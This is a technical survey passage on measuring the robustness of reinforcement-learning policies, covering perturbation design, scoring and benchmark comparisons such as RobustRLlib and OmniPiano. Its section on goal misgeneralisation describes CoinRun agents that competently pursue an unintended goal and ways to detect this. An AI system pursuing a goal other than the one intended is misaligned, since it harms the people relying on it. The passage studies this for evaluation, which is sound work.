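After deciding which component to change, a tester still has to choose how the change varies, when it acts and how large it is. For example, two testers who both add errors to a walker's joint readings can get very different results if one adds fresh noise at every step and the other adds a constant offset starting halfway through the episode.

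### Mode and timing

| Choice | Options | Example with a walker's knee motor |
|---|---|---|
| How the tester picks the value | Fixed, random or adversarial | Torque always 0.1 too low, off by a random amount, or off by whatever amount does most harm |
| How long a value lasts | One step, one episode, or a schedule | A new error each step, one error per episode, or a motor that slowly weakens |
| When it acts | Constantly or intermittently | Throughout the episode, or for one step in every hundred |

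Wibowo and colleagues recommend specifying which component changes and when, because a policy may cope with a change that is present from the start but not with one that begins partway through.

The benchmark by Gu and colleagues supports most of these combinations and lets the tester set the average and spread of the noise separately, which matters because noise with a non-zero average is partly a constant offset. One test on the four-legged Ant adds uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8, or an offset of 0.5 plus a random error of up to 0.3 either way. In another, a language model chose the false readings, with the noise level restricted to the same range. Those readings lowered PPO's performance more than the uniform noise did, and attacks every 100 steps lowered it more than attacks every 500.

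### Why noise averages out and an offset accumulates

Let $e_t$ be how far a robot's posture has strayed from the intended one. Suppose the policy's corrections leave a fraction $\rho$ of that deviation after each step, and the perturbation then adds $d_t$:

$$e_{t+1} = \rho\, e_t + d_t.$$

If $d_t$ always equals $b$, the deviation settles at $e = b/(1-\rho)$, the solution of $e = \rho e + b$. If $d_t$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance $v$ settles where $v = \rho^2 v + \sigma^2$, so the typical deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The table compares perturbations of size 1 for a policy that corrects slowly ($\rho = 0.9$) and one that overcorrects, reversing the sign of each deviation ($\rho = -0.9$).

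| Perturbation of size 1 | Slow correction | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 10 | 0.53 |
| Noise redrawn each step | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Offset that changes sign each step | 0.53 | 10 |

If the slow corrector falls when its deviation exceeds 9, the constant offset topples it after 22 steps, while Gaussian noise of the same size would topple it in fewer than one in ten episodes of 1,000 steps. For the overcorrecting policy, noise does more harm than a constant offset, and the alternating offset does the most. An adversary could find the worst pattern for either policy, which is one reason to include an adversary in the tests even when nobody is likely to attack the robot.

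Timing changes the result in the same way. The slow corrector's deviation reaches 10 if the tester applies 100 pushes of size 1 on consecutive steps, but peaks at about 1.5 if the pushes are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, because most of each push fades before the next one.

If the tester draws an offset at random once per episode, it acts as a constant offset within that episode. When the offset has a standard deviation of 1, the slow corrector's final deviation has a standard deviation of 10 across episodes. In some episodes the offset barely affects the robot, and in others the robot falls. The average return doesn't show how the outcome depends on the offset, but plotting each episode's return against its offset would.

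### Why sizes are hard to compare

The size of a perturbation depends on what is perturbed, so a sensor error of 0.1 and a 10% increase in a leg's mass aren't necessarily equally large changes. The same error can also differ in size between sensors. An error of 0.1 is nearly six degrees in a joint angle measured in radians, but about 3% of the forward speed of a robot moving at three metres per second. Gu and colleagues used noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15 on both the observations and the actions of HalfCheetah. Those experiments can show that more noise of one kind does more harm, but not whether the policy is more vulnerable to bad sensors or to bad motors.

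Ranges measured on real hardware make the comparison meaningful for a particular robot. An engineer could measure how far the joint sensors drift between calibrations and how much the legs vary in weight, then test each component at, say, the 95th percentile of its measured error. This would show which realistic fault reduces return the most. It would not cover deliberate tampering or faults that did not occur during the measurements, and the method has no obvious equivalent in a video game. Faults can also occur together, for instance when heat weakens a motor and shifts a sensor's reading, so testing them separately may miss the worst realistic combination.

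Equal total-variation budgets would put every perturbation on a scale from 0 to 1. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) sets separate limits on the changes to transitions and to rewards, with total variation as one of several possible distances. For false observations, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) uses the largest change in the action distribution that any permitted false reading can cause, a distance that also appears in Zhang and colleagues' bound on the lost return. A tester could adjust the sensor error until this distance equalled the budget for an action test, but the size of the error would then depend on the policy. A policy that responds little to its sensors would need larger errors to use up the budget, so it would face a harsher sensor test than a more sensitive policy.

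Total variation also works badly for deterministic physics. In Walker2D, making a leg one gram heavier slightly changes the next state. The original next state goes from certain to impossible, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance is small here because it measures how far the probability has moved. However, it needs a rule for combining metres with radians, which brings back the problem of units.

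Perturbations with equal budgets can also cause different losses. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, multiplies changes in transition probabilities by the number of steps in an episode before adding them to changes in reward, because a changed transition usually affects all the rewards that follow. Suppose a robot earns one point a step for 1,000 steps. Reducing the reward by 0.01 points per step lowers the return by 10 points, while a 1% chance per step of a fall that ends the episode lowers it by about 900 on average. In the narrow-path example, the same 10% rate of interference lowered policy B's return by between 0 and 2.99 points, depending on the component.

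**Curves of return against perturbation size** avoid the need to choose a single size. The tester runs the policy at several sizes, from zero to the point of failure. Curves for two policies under the same perturbation can be compared directly, and if they cross, the better policy depends on how large a perturbation the user expects. But a curve for sensor error still can't be compared directly with one for leg weight, because their horizontal axes measure different quantities.

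Combining curves with measured ranges solves much of this problem. Suppose a walker's return halves when its joint readings are wrong by 0.3 radians, and its sensors are normally accurate to within 0.05 radians. The return then halves at six times the usual error. If it also halves when the leg is 30% too heavy, and manufacturing varies the leg's mass by 10%, that is only three times the usual variation. The tester can conclude that the leg's mass is the greater concern without having to convert between radians and kilograms.

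### Five summary scores

After testing a policy in $n$ settings, the tester has $n$ average returns, $J_1 \le J_2 \le \dots \le J_n$. Any single number discards some of this information, and the choice of number can reverse the ranking. Consider three walkers in ten settings:

| Setting | How many | Best attainable return | Fast walker | Cautious walker | Stationary walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
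| Mild change | 7 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Slippery floor | 2 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Severe wind | 1 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the nominal environment, the three policies have returns of 5,000, 3,500 and 1,000. The stationary walker gets one point per timestep for staying upright.

| Score | Definition | Fast | Cautious | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i$ | **3,500** | 2,800 | 1,000 |
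| Worst case | $J_1$ | 500 | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Mean of the worst 30% | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \le k} J_i$, with $k = 0.3n$ | 1,167 | **2,333** | 1,000 |
| Share of nominal return retained | Mean divided by nominal return | 70% | 80% | **100%** |
| Largest gap to best attainable | $\max_{M'}\big[\max_{\pi'} J_{M'}(\pi') - J_{M'}(\pi)\big]$ | 2,500 | **2,000** | 4,000 |

The mean is useful when a user expects to encounter the test settings in about the proportions tested and can tolerate occasional failures. It depends heavily on those proportions, which testers often choose for convenience.

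The worst-case return suits safety requirements, but here it mostly reflects the severe wind, in which no policy could earn more than 1,200. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, identify the same problem in training, where maximising the worst-case return can fail if some situations allow only a low return. The observed minimum also depends on how many settings and episodes the tester runs, so minimum scores are comparable only if those numbers are the same. If 1% of episodes end in a fall, ten episodes have a 10% chance of including one, and 300 have a 95% chance.

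The mean of the worst fraction of results, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is less sensitive to a single extreme result than the minimum is. The tester has to state the fraction and whether it refers to settings or episodes, because the worst 10% of episodes could include a few falls from every setting even if the worst 10% of settings all involve wind.

Like the generalisation gap, the share of return retained favours policies with low unperturbed returns. It also changes if the designer adds a constant to the reward. Without the bonus for staying upright, the stationary walker's return would have been 0 with and without the perturbation, so its share retained would have been undefined. Percentages are also hard to interpret when returns are negative. Normalising returns with fixed reference scores, as *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does, can help because a policy's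 low unperturbed score then doesn't inflate its result. A simpler safeguard is to report both the perturbed score and the drop. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, does this for each model's accuracy, with a 95% interval for each number.

The gap to the best attainable return, also called regret, is the only one of the five that distinguishes a bad policy from a task on which no policy can do well. The fast walker scores only 500 points in severe wind, but this is just 700 short of the maximum there, whereas its 1,500 points on the slippery floor are 2,500 short. The extra information is in the gap for each setting. Averaging the gaps ranks policies in the same order as averaging the returns, because the best attainable return in each setting is the same for all policies.

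The gap between a policy's return and the best attainable return is hard to measure because the best attainable return is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a graph algorithm to calculate it exactly for small mazes. They also tried a substitute that requires no knowledge of the task, the highest return reached on that level during training. This worked poorly in a task with keys and chests, partly because the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. Using the best score from several retrained policies will similarly underestimate the gap if none of them is close to optimal. In a random environment, a single lucky episode can instead lead a tester to overestimate the gap.

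### Variation between training seeds

Two runs of the same training program with different random seeds can produce policies with similar nominal returns but different weaknesses. Running one policy for 1,000 episodes measures that policy accurately but gives almost no information about what the training method usually produces. Testing a single policy is acceptable when deciding whether to deploy it, but comparing the robustness of two training methods requires several separately trained policies from each.

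Results from only a few seeds are very uncertain. If the standard deviation of average returns across seeds is 600 points, the usual 95% confidence interval for a method's average is about ±1,490 points with three seeds and ±430 with ten. The tester should calculate the loss for each seed before averaging, because a policy may lose more points only because its nominal return was higher.

### The principle of unchanged optimality

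The gap score assumes that some policy could have earned the best attainable return in each setting, but it doesn't require the same policy to do so in all of them. Irpan and Song (2019) argue in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a good benchmark should meet the stricter condition that one policy is optimal in every training and test environment.

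The principle that one policy should be able to act optimally in every version of a test comes from image classification. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after a tester flips or brightens it, so one classifier can be right about every version. Similarly, changing irrelevant background textures in a video game doesn't change the best move. New random starting positions also satisfy the principle if the policy observes its position.

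When gravity or friction changes without being observed, a policy's observations may not be enough to determine the best action. A typical simulated robot receives the positions and velocities of its joints. Gravity affects how the velocities change, so readings from a single moment don't reveal it. A policy without memory therefore has to respond the same way to identical readings under weak and strong gravity, even when the best actions differ.

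Suppose the robot that needs short steps on ice and long steps on carpet earns these returns:

| Gait | Return on ice | Return on carpet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short steps | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Long steps | 500 | 4,000 | 2,250 |
| Best gait for each floor | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 |

A policy that can't tell which floor it is on does best by taking short steps, but its average return is then 1,000 points lower than that of specialists for each floor. A tester who made this comparison would mistake missing information for poor generalisation.

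As a remedy, Irpan and Song propose giving the policy everything it needs to predict the best action, through either its observations or its memory. They cite earlier work in which a robot policy with memory, trained under varied physics, learned to represent the physical parameters in its internal state.

Realistic changes often break the principle. A robot on an unfamiliar floor does not receive the friction coefficient, so a test that excluded hidden changes would be a poor guide to how it will cope. Irpan and Song accept that a policy with a good average may be enough in practice if the aim is robustness. They worry that such a policy need not be optimal in any single environment, which undermines theoretical analysis that assumes a shared optimum. The principle is therefore more useful for interpreting tests than for deciding which ones to allow. When a test breaks it, the fair comparison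 is with the best policy that has the same observations and memory. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar adjustment in their theory for partially observed tasks by allowing for the regret that even the best fixed policy must incur.

### Unseen environments as partly observed ones

In the ice example, the tester hides something from the policy. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that a similar problem arises when nothing is hidden. In its example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot receives a hand-drawn map that fully identifies the enclosure, so the task is formally fully observed. It can also look through the windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo.

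In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map is the better strategy. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would have been better. The new maps contain the information the robot needs, but its limited training leaves uncertainty about how to read them. Ghosh and colleagues show that acting well under this uncertainty is equivalent to solving a partially observed task in which the hidden part is which of several possible environments the robot is in.

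In one experiment, an agent guesses what a picture of clothing shows, loses a point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. A standard DQN agent always repeated its first guess. This was harmless in training, but when the agent misclassified a new picture, it kept making the same wrong guess and losing points.

Suppose an agent thinks that a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36, that these beliefs are accurate, and that it may guess at most 20 times. If it always guesses "shirt", it loses $0.36 \times 20 = 7.2$ points on average. An agent with memory can try "shirt" and then "coat", and loses only 0.36 points on average. Without memory, the agent does best by guessing at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. It then guesses "shirt" four times in seven and loses about 0.96 points on average.

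This explains how memory and randomised behaviour can help in a new environment even when neither helps in training. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be in each situation, so this doesn't justify adding the same amount everywhere. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose methods, including maximum-entropy training, can therefore do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy.

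They also built a training method on this idea. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises disagreement between them, and combines them so as to keep any action that at least one of them favours. On new levels, it beat PPO in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell below that of its untrained starting policy, while the new method avoided this decline. Some of the gain came from using several policies, since an ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO in the maze game, though by less.

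Many evaluation scripts always take a policy's most probable action instead of sampling from its action probabilities. In an unfamiliar environment, this can turn a recoverable mistake into an endless loop. Wiping the policy's memory during an episode could have the same effect. A report should therefore state how the policy chose its actions, and ideally give scores for both methods.

### Lost competence and wrong goals

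A low return can mean that the policy no longer acts competently, or that it is competently pursuing a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the second possibility in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the original version, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the coin is always at the far right, so even tests on unseen levels can't show whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or just to run to the right.

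Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin changes only the starting state, and the agents could see it in its new place. They had kept their skills but had learned a different goal from the intended one, and the two goals matched throughout training. The experiment remains a standard illustration of *goal misgeneralisation* and appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

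The return alone can hide this failure almost completely. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an ordinary agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The baseline agent collected it that often because the coin often lies on the route to the right, and the small difference could come from better avoidance of hazards, so the ordinary agent's rate is not good evidence of partial success.

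Several measurements can separate the two explanations:

- **Outcomes.** The tester counts how often the agent reaches the coin, reaches the end without it, dies or gets stuck. Deaths and getting stuck suggest lost competence.
- **A baseline that ignores the goal.** Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible to find out how often an agent would touch it by accident.
- **Return under the suspected goal.** The tester rescores the recorded episodes as if the reward were for reaching the end. A high score there and a low score on the real task indicate a wrong goal.
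- **A test that separates rival explanations.** Langosco and colleagues replaced the solid wall at the end with one that the agent could pass through. It carried on to the right in all 114 cases, so it was not aiming for the wall.

The agent's reward estimates would have given the wrong answer in the last test, since they were highest just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test, which compares how well a recorded path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits an unoptimised rule. In a small grid, the test gave wrong-goal paths a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed and gave paths that imitated lost competence a 7% probability. However, they had generated these paths to represent each type, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

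More varied training can prevent the problem, but the amount needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in one corner of a maze. The mouse kept heading for the corner unless about 10% of training levels put the cheese elsewhere. Using an adversary to select levels where the mouse's return was far below the best attainable reduced the required share to 1% or less. The same search could help testers find levels where the intended goal and a suspected substitute lead to different behaviour.

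All these tests require the tester to guess in advance which wrong goal an agent may have learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that dependence by recording choices instead of returns. They trained 108 agents to reach one or two coloured shapes, then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24. For each pair, they recorded which object the agent reached first and how often it reached neither. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the others, so the agents' behaviour with unfamiliar objects was far from random. Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. The method still covers only goals that the tester can represent as objects to choose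 between.

An agent pursuing the wrong goal can also do harm that the return does not measure. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that distance from the optimum can't distinguish a disappointing result from a damaging one, and propose comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. In CoinRun the lowest possible return is zero, which an agent also earns by standing still. A delivery robot with a similar reward would score zero whether it stayed at its charging point or knocked over a vase on the way to the wrong room, so the tester would have to count breakages separately.

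## Experiments that compare the three kinds on the same policies

Most robustness experiments make only one kind of change, so they can't show whether a policy copes better with bad sensors, inaccurate motors or altered physics. That comparison requires testing the same policy under all three. Several studies have done at least part of this, and they rank the three kinds differently.

### Five disturbances on a balancing pole

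Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, ran an early comparison on a simulated cart-pole, in which a policy pushes a cart left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. They trained policies with PPO, SAC, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) and RAP, a version of RARL that trains against a population of adversaries. The only disturbances during training came from the RARL and RAP adversaries.

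In the tests, Glossop and colleagues introduced a disturbance at one of three points. An observation disturbance altered the policy's four readings (the cart's position, the pole's angle and the speed of each). An action disturbance added a force to the policy's push on the cart, and a dynamics disturbance tapped the top of the pole. Each disturbance took one of five shapes, and the researchers ran 25 episodes at each strength.

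| Shape | Dynamics | Actions | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise, redrawn at every step | Return fell steadily | Little effect | Little effect |
| Step, a sudden change that stays | Large loss even at low strength | PPO nearly perfect up to about 5 newtons | Sharp fall once the policy lost its balance |
| Impulse, lasting two steps | Sharp fall | Sharp fall | Little effect, even at very high strength |
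| Sawtooth wave | Low return for all four | PPO held up best | Return soon fell to zero |
| Triangle wave | Similar to sawtooth | Similar to sawtooth | Return fell to zero even sooner |

Glossop and colleagues concluded that policies tolerate action disturbances better than the other two kinds. The results for the two periodic waves support this, but the other results don't clearly support it. Under white noise, the policies handled false readings about as well as altered actions. Under impulses, only false readings did little harm.

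The likely reason is that a two-step impulse in the readings, however large, causes at most two badly chosen pushes, and the pole can stay up despite them. An impulse added directly to the force on the cart can be stronger than any push the policy would make. A periodic wave in the readings never stops, so the policy corrects nonexistent errors for the whole episode.

As usual, the sizes of the disturbances also can't be compared directly, because the observation errors are in metres and radians while the other two disturbances are in newtons. Even the two forces aren't equivalent, because a tap at the top of the pole tips it directly, but the policy can cancel an unwanted push on the cart with its next push.

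The scoring may also hide some failures, because the score is the average reward per time step and an episode isn't penalised for the time steps it loses when the pole falls early. Every test episode also began from the same state, so 25 episodes with an identical step or impulse perturbation are less informative than 25 with fresh noise.

### Noise during training

Glossop and colleagues then asked whether training with noise would improve the policies' performance. They trained PPO and RAP for a million steps at several levels of white noise and tested each policy at several levels. The policies trained with little or no noise almost always did best, even in the noisy tests. Training with heavy noise in the dynamics helped slightly when the test noise was also heavy. Training with noise in the observations reduced the return almost to zero.

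This looks like the Indoor-Training Effect, in which agents trained in the original game beat agents trained in the altered one. However, the near-zero returns suggest that the policies trained with noisy observations never learned to balance the pole. Glossop and colleagues tried extending PPO's training to two million steps only for dynamics noise, and it didn't solve the problem.

Varying the physics during training worked much better. This method, called *domain randomisation*, draws new physical parameters for each episode. Glossop and colleagues varied the pole's length and mass and the cart's mass, and measured how far the system strayed from the upright, centred position. These are the errors for ordinary PPO and for PPO trained with the widest range of parameters:

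| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO with varied physics |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| All parameters 1.5 times normal | 17.27 | 0.18 |
| Noise in observations and actions | 2.53 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.58 | 1.51 |

Training with varied physics therefore reduced the error under noise and external forces as well as under changed physics, but made performance slightly worse on the unperturbed task. The evidence is weakest for noise, because ordinary PPO's error in that test varied greatly. On a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circular path, PPO with varied physics never became as accurate as ordinary PPO and had no clear advantage in most of the tests.

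Gu and colleagues got a more favourable result for noisy training in 2025, when they added noise to HalfCheetah's observations or actions. They trained some PPO policies with this noise and others without it, then tested both groups with noise. Returns fell in both groups as the noise increased, but they fell faster for the policies trained without it.

The two studies may disagree because they use different tasks. If a cart-pole loses its balance early, the policy learns little from the rest of the attempt, whereas a HalfCheetah episode continues even if the robot tips over. The choice of algorithm also matters. Gu and colleagues tested two algorithms that aim to keep a walking robot within safety limits. CRPO quickly got worse when noise disturbed its training, while PCRPO did better with the noise than without it.

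Some of the smaller differences in Gu and colleagues' benchmark may be due to chance. For example, they report that PPO's return on the four-legged Ant fell when they disturbed its actions every 50 steps, even at a strength of only 0.01. Such a small and infrequent error should hardly affect the robot. They used three training seeds per method, so ordinary variation between runs could explain part of the drop.

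The benchmark can disrupt all three links, but the published experiments don't compare them on the same policies. Gu and colleagues used PPO and SAC to study noisy observations and actions. For changes to the environment, they switched to other algorithms and often to other robots. For instance, they tested OMPO with changing gravity and wind on Ant and with a changing body shape on Hopper. These results show that each kind of disruption can do harm, but not which kind does the most.

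### How RobustRLlib specifies a perturbation

Chen and colleagues published the broadest comparison in October 2026. Their benchmark, RobustRLlib, includes 23 algorithms: six standard ones, 15 designed for robustness, and two designed for both robustness and safety. The benchmark uses the same seven fields to describe every perturbation. The example below is a Hopper test in which the motors gradually weaken.

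| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Which part of the loop changes? | Dynamics |
| Factor | Which quantity changes? | Motor strength |
| Mode | How does the tester construct the change? | Non-stationary |
| Magnitude | How far is it from normal? | 0.8 times normal |
| Resampling rule | When does the tester draw a new value? | Never |
| Schedule (optional) | How does the size vary during an episode? | Falls steadily over 1,000 steps |
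| Seed | Which random draws does the test use? | Any fixed number |

A report that lists all seven fields leaves little doubt about what the tester did.

RobustRLlib groups perturbations by six sources. Four are the dynamics, observations, actions and rewards. The fifth is delays, which includes both late sensors and late motors, even though one affects observations and the other affects actions. The sixth is "semantic" changes, such as a blurred camera image or a moved goal. Chen and colleagues change the reward only during training.

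They trained each method with five random seeds, froze the resulting policies, and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition. To combine results across tasks, they converted returns to a common scale, on which 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 is that of an expert or another strong reference. On Hopper, for example, 0 corresponds to a return of −20 and 100 to a return of 3,234.

The benchmark has 273 perturbation configurations. The main grid contains 220, across locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Another 44 are for comparing different sources of change on Hopper, and the remaining nine are for tests that combine several changes.

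### What the main grid covers

Chen and colleagues ran 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones on the main grid, at four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level raised or lowered a quantity such as gravity by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew larger. The robust methods scored higher than the standard ones on average, by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 at the most severe.

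This result concerns a narrower set of changes than the size of the grid suggests:

| What changes | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Strength of the motors or engine | 76 |
| Build of the robot or vehicle | 58 |
| Gravity | 54 |
| Friction | 18 |
| Wind | 6 |
| Adversarial changes to actions | 8 |
| Observations | 0 |

Chen and colleagues class motor strength as part of the dynamics, which makes 212 of the 220 configurations dynamics changes. If a weak motor were counted as an action perturbation instead, there would be 136 dynamics changes and 84 action changes. None of the configurations includes false observations, so the lead of 10.3 points is evidence about altered physics and motors but not about faulty sensors.

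DR-SAC, which combines SAC with domain randomisation, was trained on the walking robots with gravity, body and motor strength varying by up to 10% either way. The mildest tests lie at the edge of that range, so the more severe tests are better evidence of how it performs in conditions it was not trained on.

### Gains over a method's own base algorithm

A robust method usually adds something to an existing algorithm, called its *base*. If the base is strong, the robust method can beat most standard algorithms even if the addition does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore report two gains for each family of methods, one over the method's own base and one over the average of all six standard algorithms.

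The distinction matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where a policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience, while *online* methods keep interacting with the simulator. The table gives both gains in points, with 95% intervals. The last column shows how many methods had a matching base and so contributed to the first gain.

| Family | Gain over own base | Gain over all standard methods | Methods with a matching base |
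|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning method | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) | 3 |
| Online, altered training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning method | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) | 1 |
| Offline, changed training data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) | 1 |
| Offline, futures generated by a learned model | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) | 3 |

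The three offline methods in the last row have the largest gain over the standard methods, 9.8 points, but they may be no better than the algorithm they build on. All three use implicit Q-learning (IQL), which by itself beat the average standard method by about 7.3 points, so most of the gain came from choosing a good base.

An engineer choosing among finished policies can reasonably pick the one with the highest score, wherever its advantage came from, but a researcher testing whether a robustness technique works needs the gain over the base. Using the pooled figures calls for caution even from the engineer, because four of the six standard methods learned offline, and the offline and online tests share only three of their six tasks. The pooled gain of an online method therefore partly reflects differences between tasks and between ways of learning.

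Some of the gain over the base may also come from extra training. Two of the three methods in the first row, ATLA-PPO and ATLA-SA-PPO, trained for about five million steps, while ordinary PPO trained for two million. Chen and colleagues used these numbers to match the original work on ATLA. This keeps the comparison consistent with earlier results, but it doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of longer training.

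### Whether a method is best at what it was designed for

The 44 Hopper configurations allow a direct comparison between kinds of change. They include five settings each for observations, actions, dynamics and delays. Chen and colleagues applied these separately to online and offline policies. The observation settings range from random noise to gradient attacks. The action settings include a constant offset and an adversary that opposes the chosen action. The dynamics settings include a 60-newton push to the torso.

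Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains a policy with memory against a learned observation adversary, did best under changed observations and changed actions. The best offline method varied with the kind of change. Chen and colleagues conclude that the change a method targets doesn't reliably predict where it will do best.

Their online results support a weaker version of that conclusion. Each of the two leading methods came first on the kind of change it was designed for, but also on another kind. RARL, which is designed for changed dynamics, did not come first on any kind. The kind of change a method is designed for is therefore some guide to its strengths, but not enough to choose a method without testing it.

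Training against false observations may help with altered actions because the policy practises recovering from wrong actions. ATLA-SA-PPO's memory and longer training could also explain its lead. DR-SAC's lead on dynamics is easier to explain, because three of the five dynamics settings changed motor strength and it had trained on such changes.

Glossop and colleagues found a similar pattern on the cart-pole. During training, RARL's adversary tapped the pole, and RAP's adversaries disturbed the actions. The table gives the errors for one version of each, and lower is again better.

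| Test | PPO | RARL | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Strong action noise | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Mild taps on the pole | 20.1 | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| All parameters 1.5 times normal | 17.6 | 5.8 | 16.9 |

RARL's training helped with taps, as intended, and with changed physical parameters, but it led to a much larger error when nothing had changed. RAP trained policies against disturbed actions but had almost no advantage over PPO in the action-noise test, because PPO already handled that noise well and a method can only show a benefit on a disturbance that harms ordinary policies.

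In the piano-playing experiments in *OmniPiano* (November 2026), A2P-SAC performed well when Gaussian noise disturbed the actions, as expected of a method designed for altered actions. Ordinary SAC also performed well, and both did better than PPO, so the choice of base algorithm may again have mattered more than the robustness technique.

### Robots that move to target positions

Changes to the dynamics greatly reduce performance on Hopper and the cart-pole, where the policy chooses forces or torques. Results from robot hands and arms look quite different.

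*OmniPiano* tested PPO on playing *Clair de Lune* with two simulated hands and *Für Elise* with three. The tests disturbed the actions, observations, rewards, gravity, friction between fingers and keys, and the starting pose of the hands. Changes to actions and starting poses lowered performance most, while changes to gravity and friction generally did less harm. This is almost the reverse of Glossop and colleagues' conclusion that policies tolerate action disturbances best.

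Chen and colleagues found an even larger contrast with π0.5, a robot policy that takes camera images and instructions as input. They trained it without reinforcement learning, on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse, and then tested it under eight kinds of change. The policy kept 95% of its normal performance at the largest change in gravity but only 33% at the strongest blur.

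Much of this is probably explained by what an action means in each task. The piano policy outputs target angles for the joints, and π0.5's commands are also in radians. If gravity pulls a joint away from its target, the motor's controller pushes it back before the policy has to respond. A policy that outputs torques doesn't get this correction. But noise in a target angle can send a finger to the wrong key, because the controller moves the joint towards whatever target it receives.

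The results also depend on which observations are perturbed and how. *OmniPiano* disturbed the readings of the hands and keys but not the information about which notes to play. Corrupting that information could have done far more damage. In the π0.5 tests, the strongest blur changed the images by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered the same images about seven times as much and had almost no effect. The size of a change to an image is therefore a poor guide to its harm. Korkmaz found the same in 2023 with Atari policies, although brightness changes were among the harmful ones there.

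The π0.5 result is limited to one policy on one task, and Chen and colleagues scored the policy by how closely its joints followed a recorded demonstration. A robot that inserted the battery another way would lose points, and one that followed the recording closely might still drop it. An important strength of the test is that it includes realistic conditions as well as extreme ones. Chen and colleagues measured some of the same errors on a physical robot and found a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.02 radians, which both correspond to the second of the four severity levels.

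*RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares image changes and action noise across a larger group of robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The table gives percentage success rates for five of the policies. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT learned only from demonstrations, and the other three also used reinforcement learning.

| Model | Image shifted | Image rotated | Parts of image erased | Action noise 0.1 | Action noise 0.3 | Rotation and noise 0.1 |
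|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.4 | 41.6 | 73.6 | 53.6 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 40.2 | 75.1 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 20.7 | 69.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 39.5 | 79.0 | 95.6 | 84.7 | 18.8 | 78.2 |
| RobustVLA | 42.1 | 82.6 | 96.9 | 88.5 | 22.7 | 78.7 |
| RobustVLA-C | 41.1 | 82.8 | 96.5 | 88.9 | 21.8 | 82.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate ranges from 40% to 96% across these image changes and from 21% to 87% across the action noise levels, so the table can't show which kind of change is worse. A tester who chose erased patches and strong action noise would conclude that the model handles image changes better than action noise, while one who chose shifted images and mild noise would conclude the opposite.

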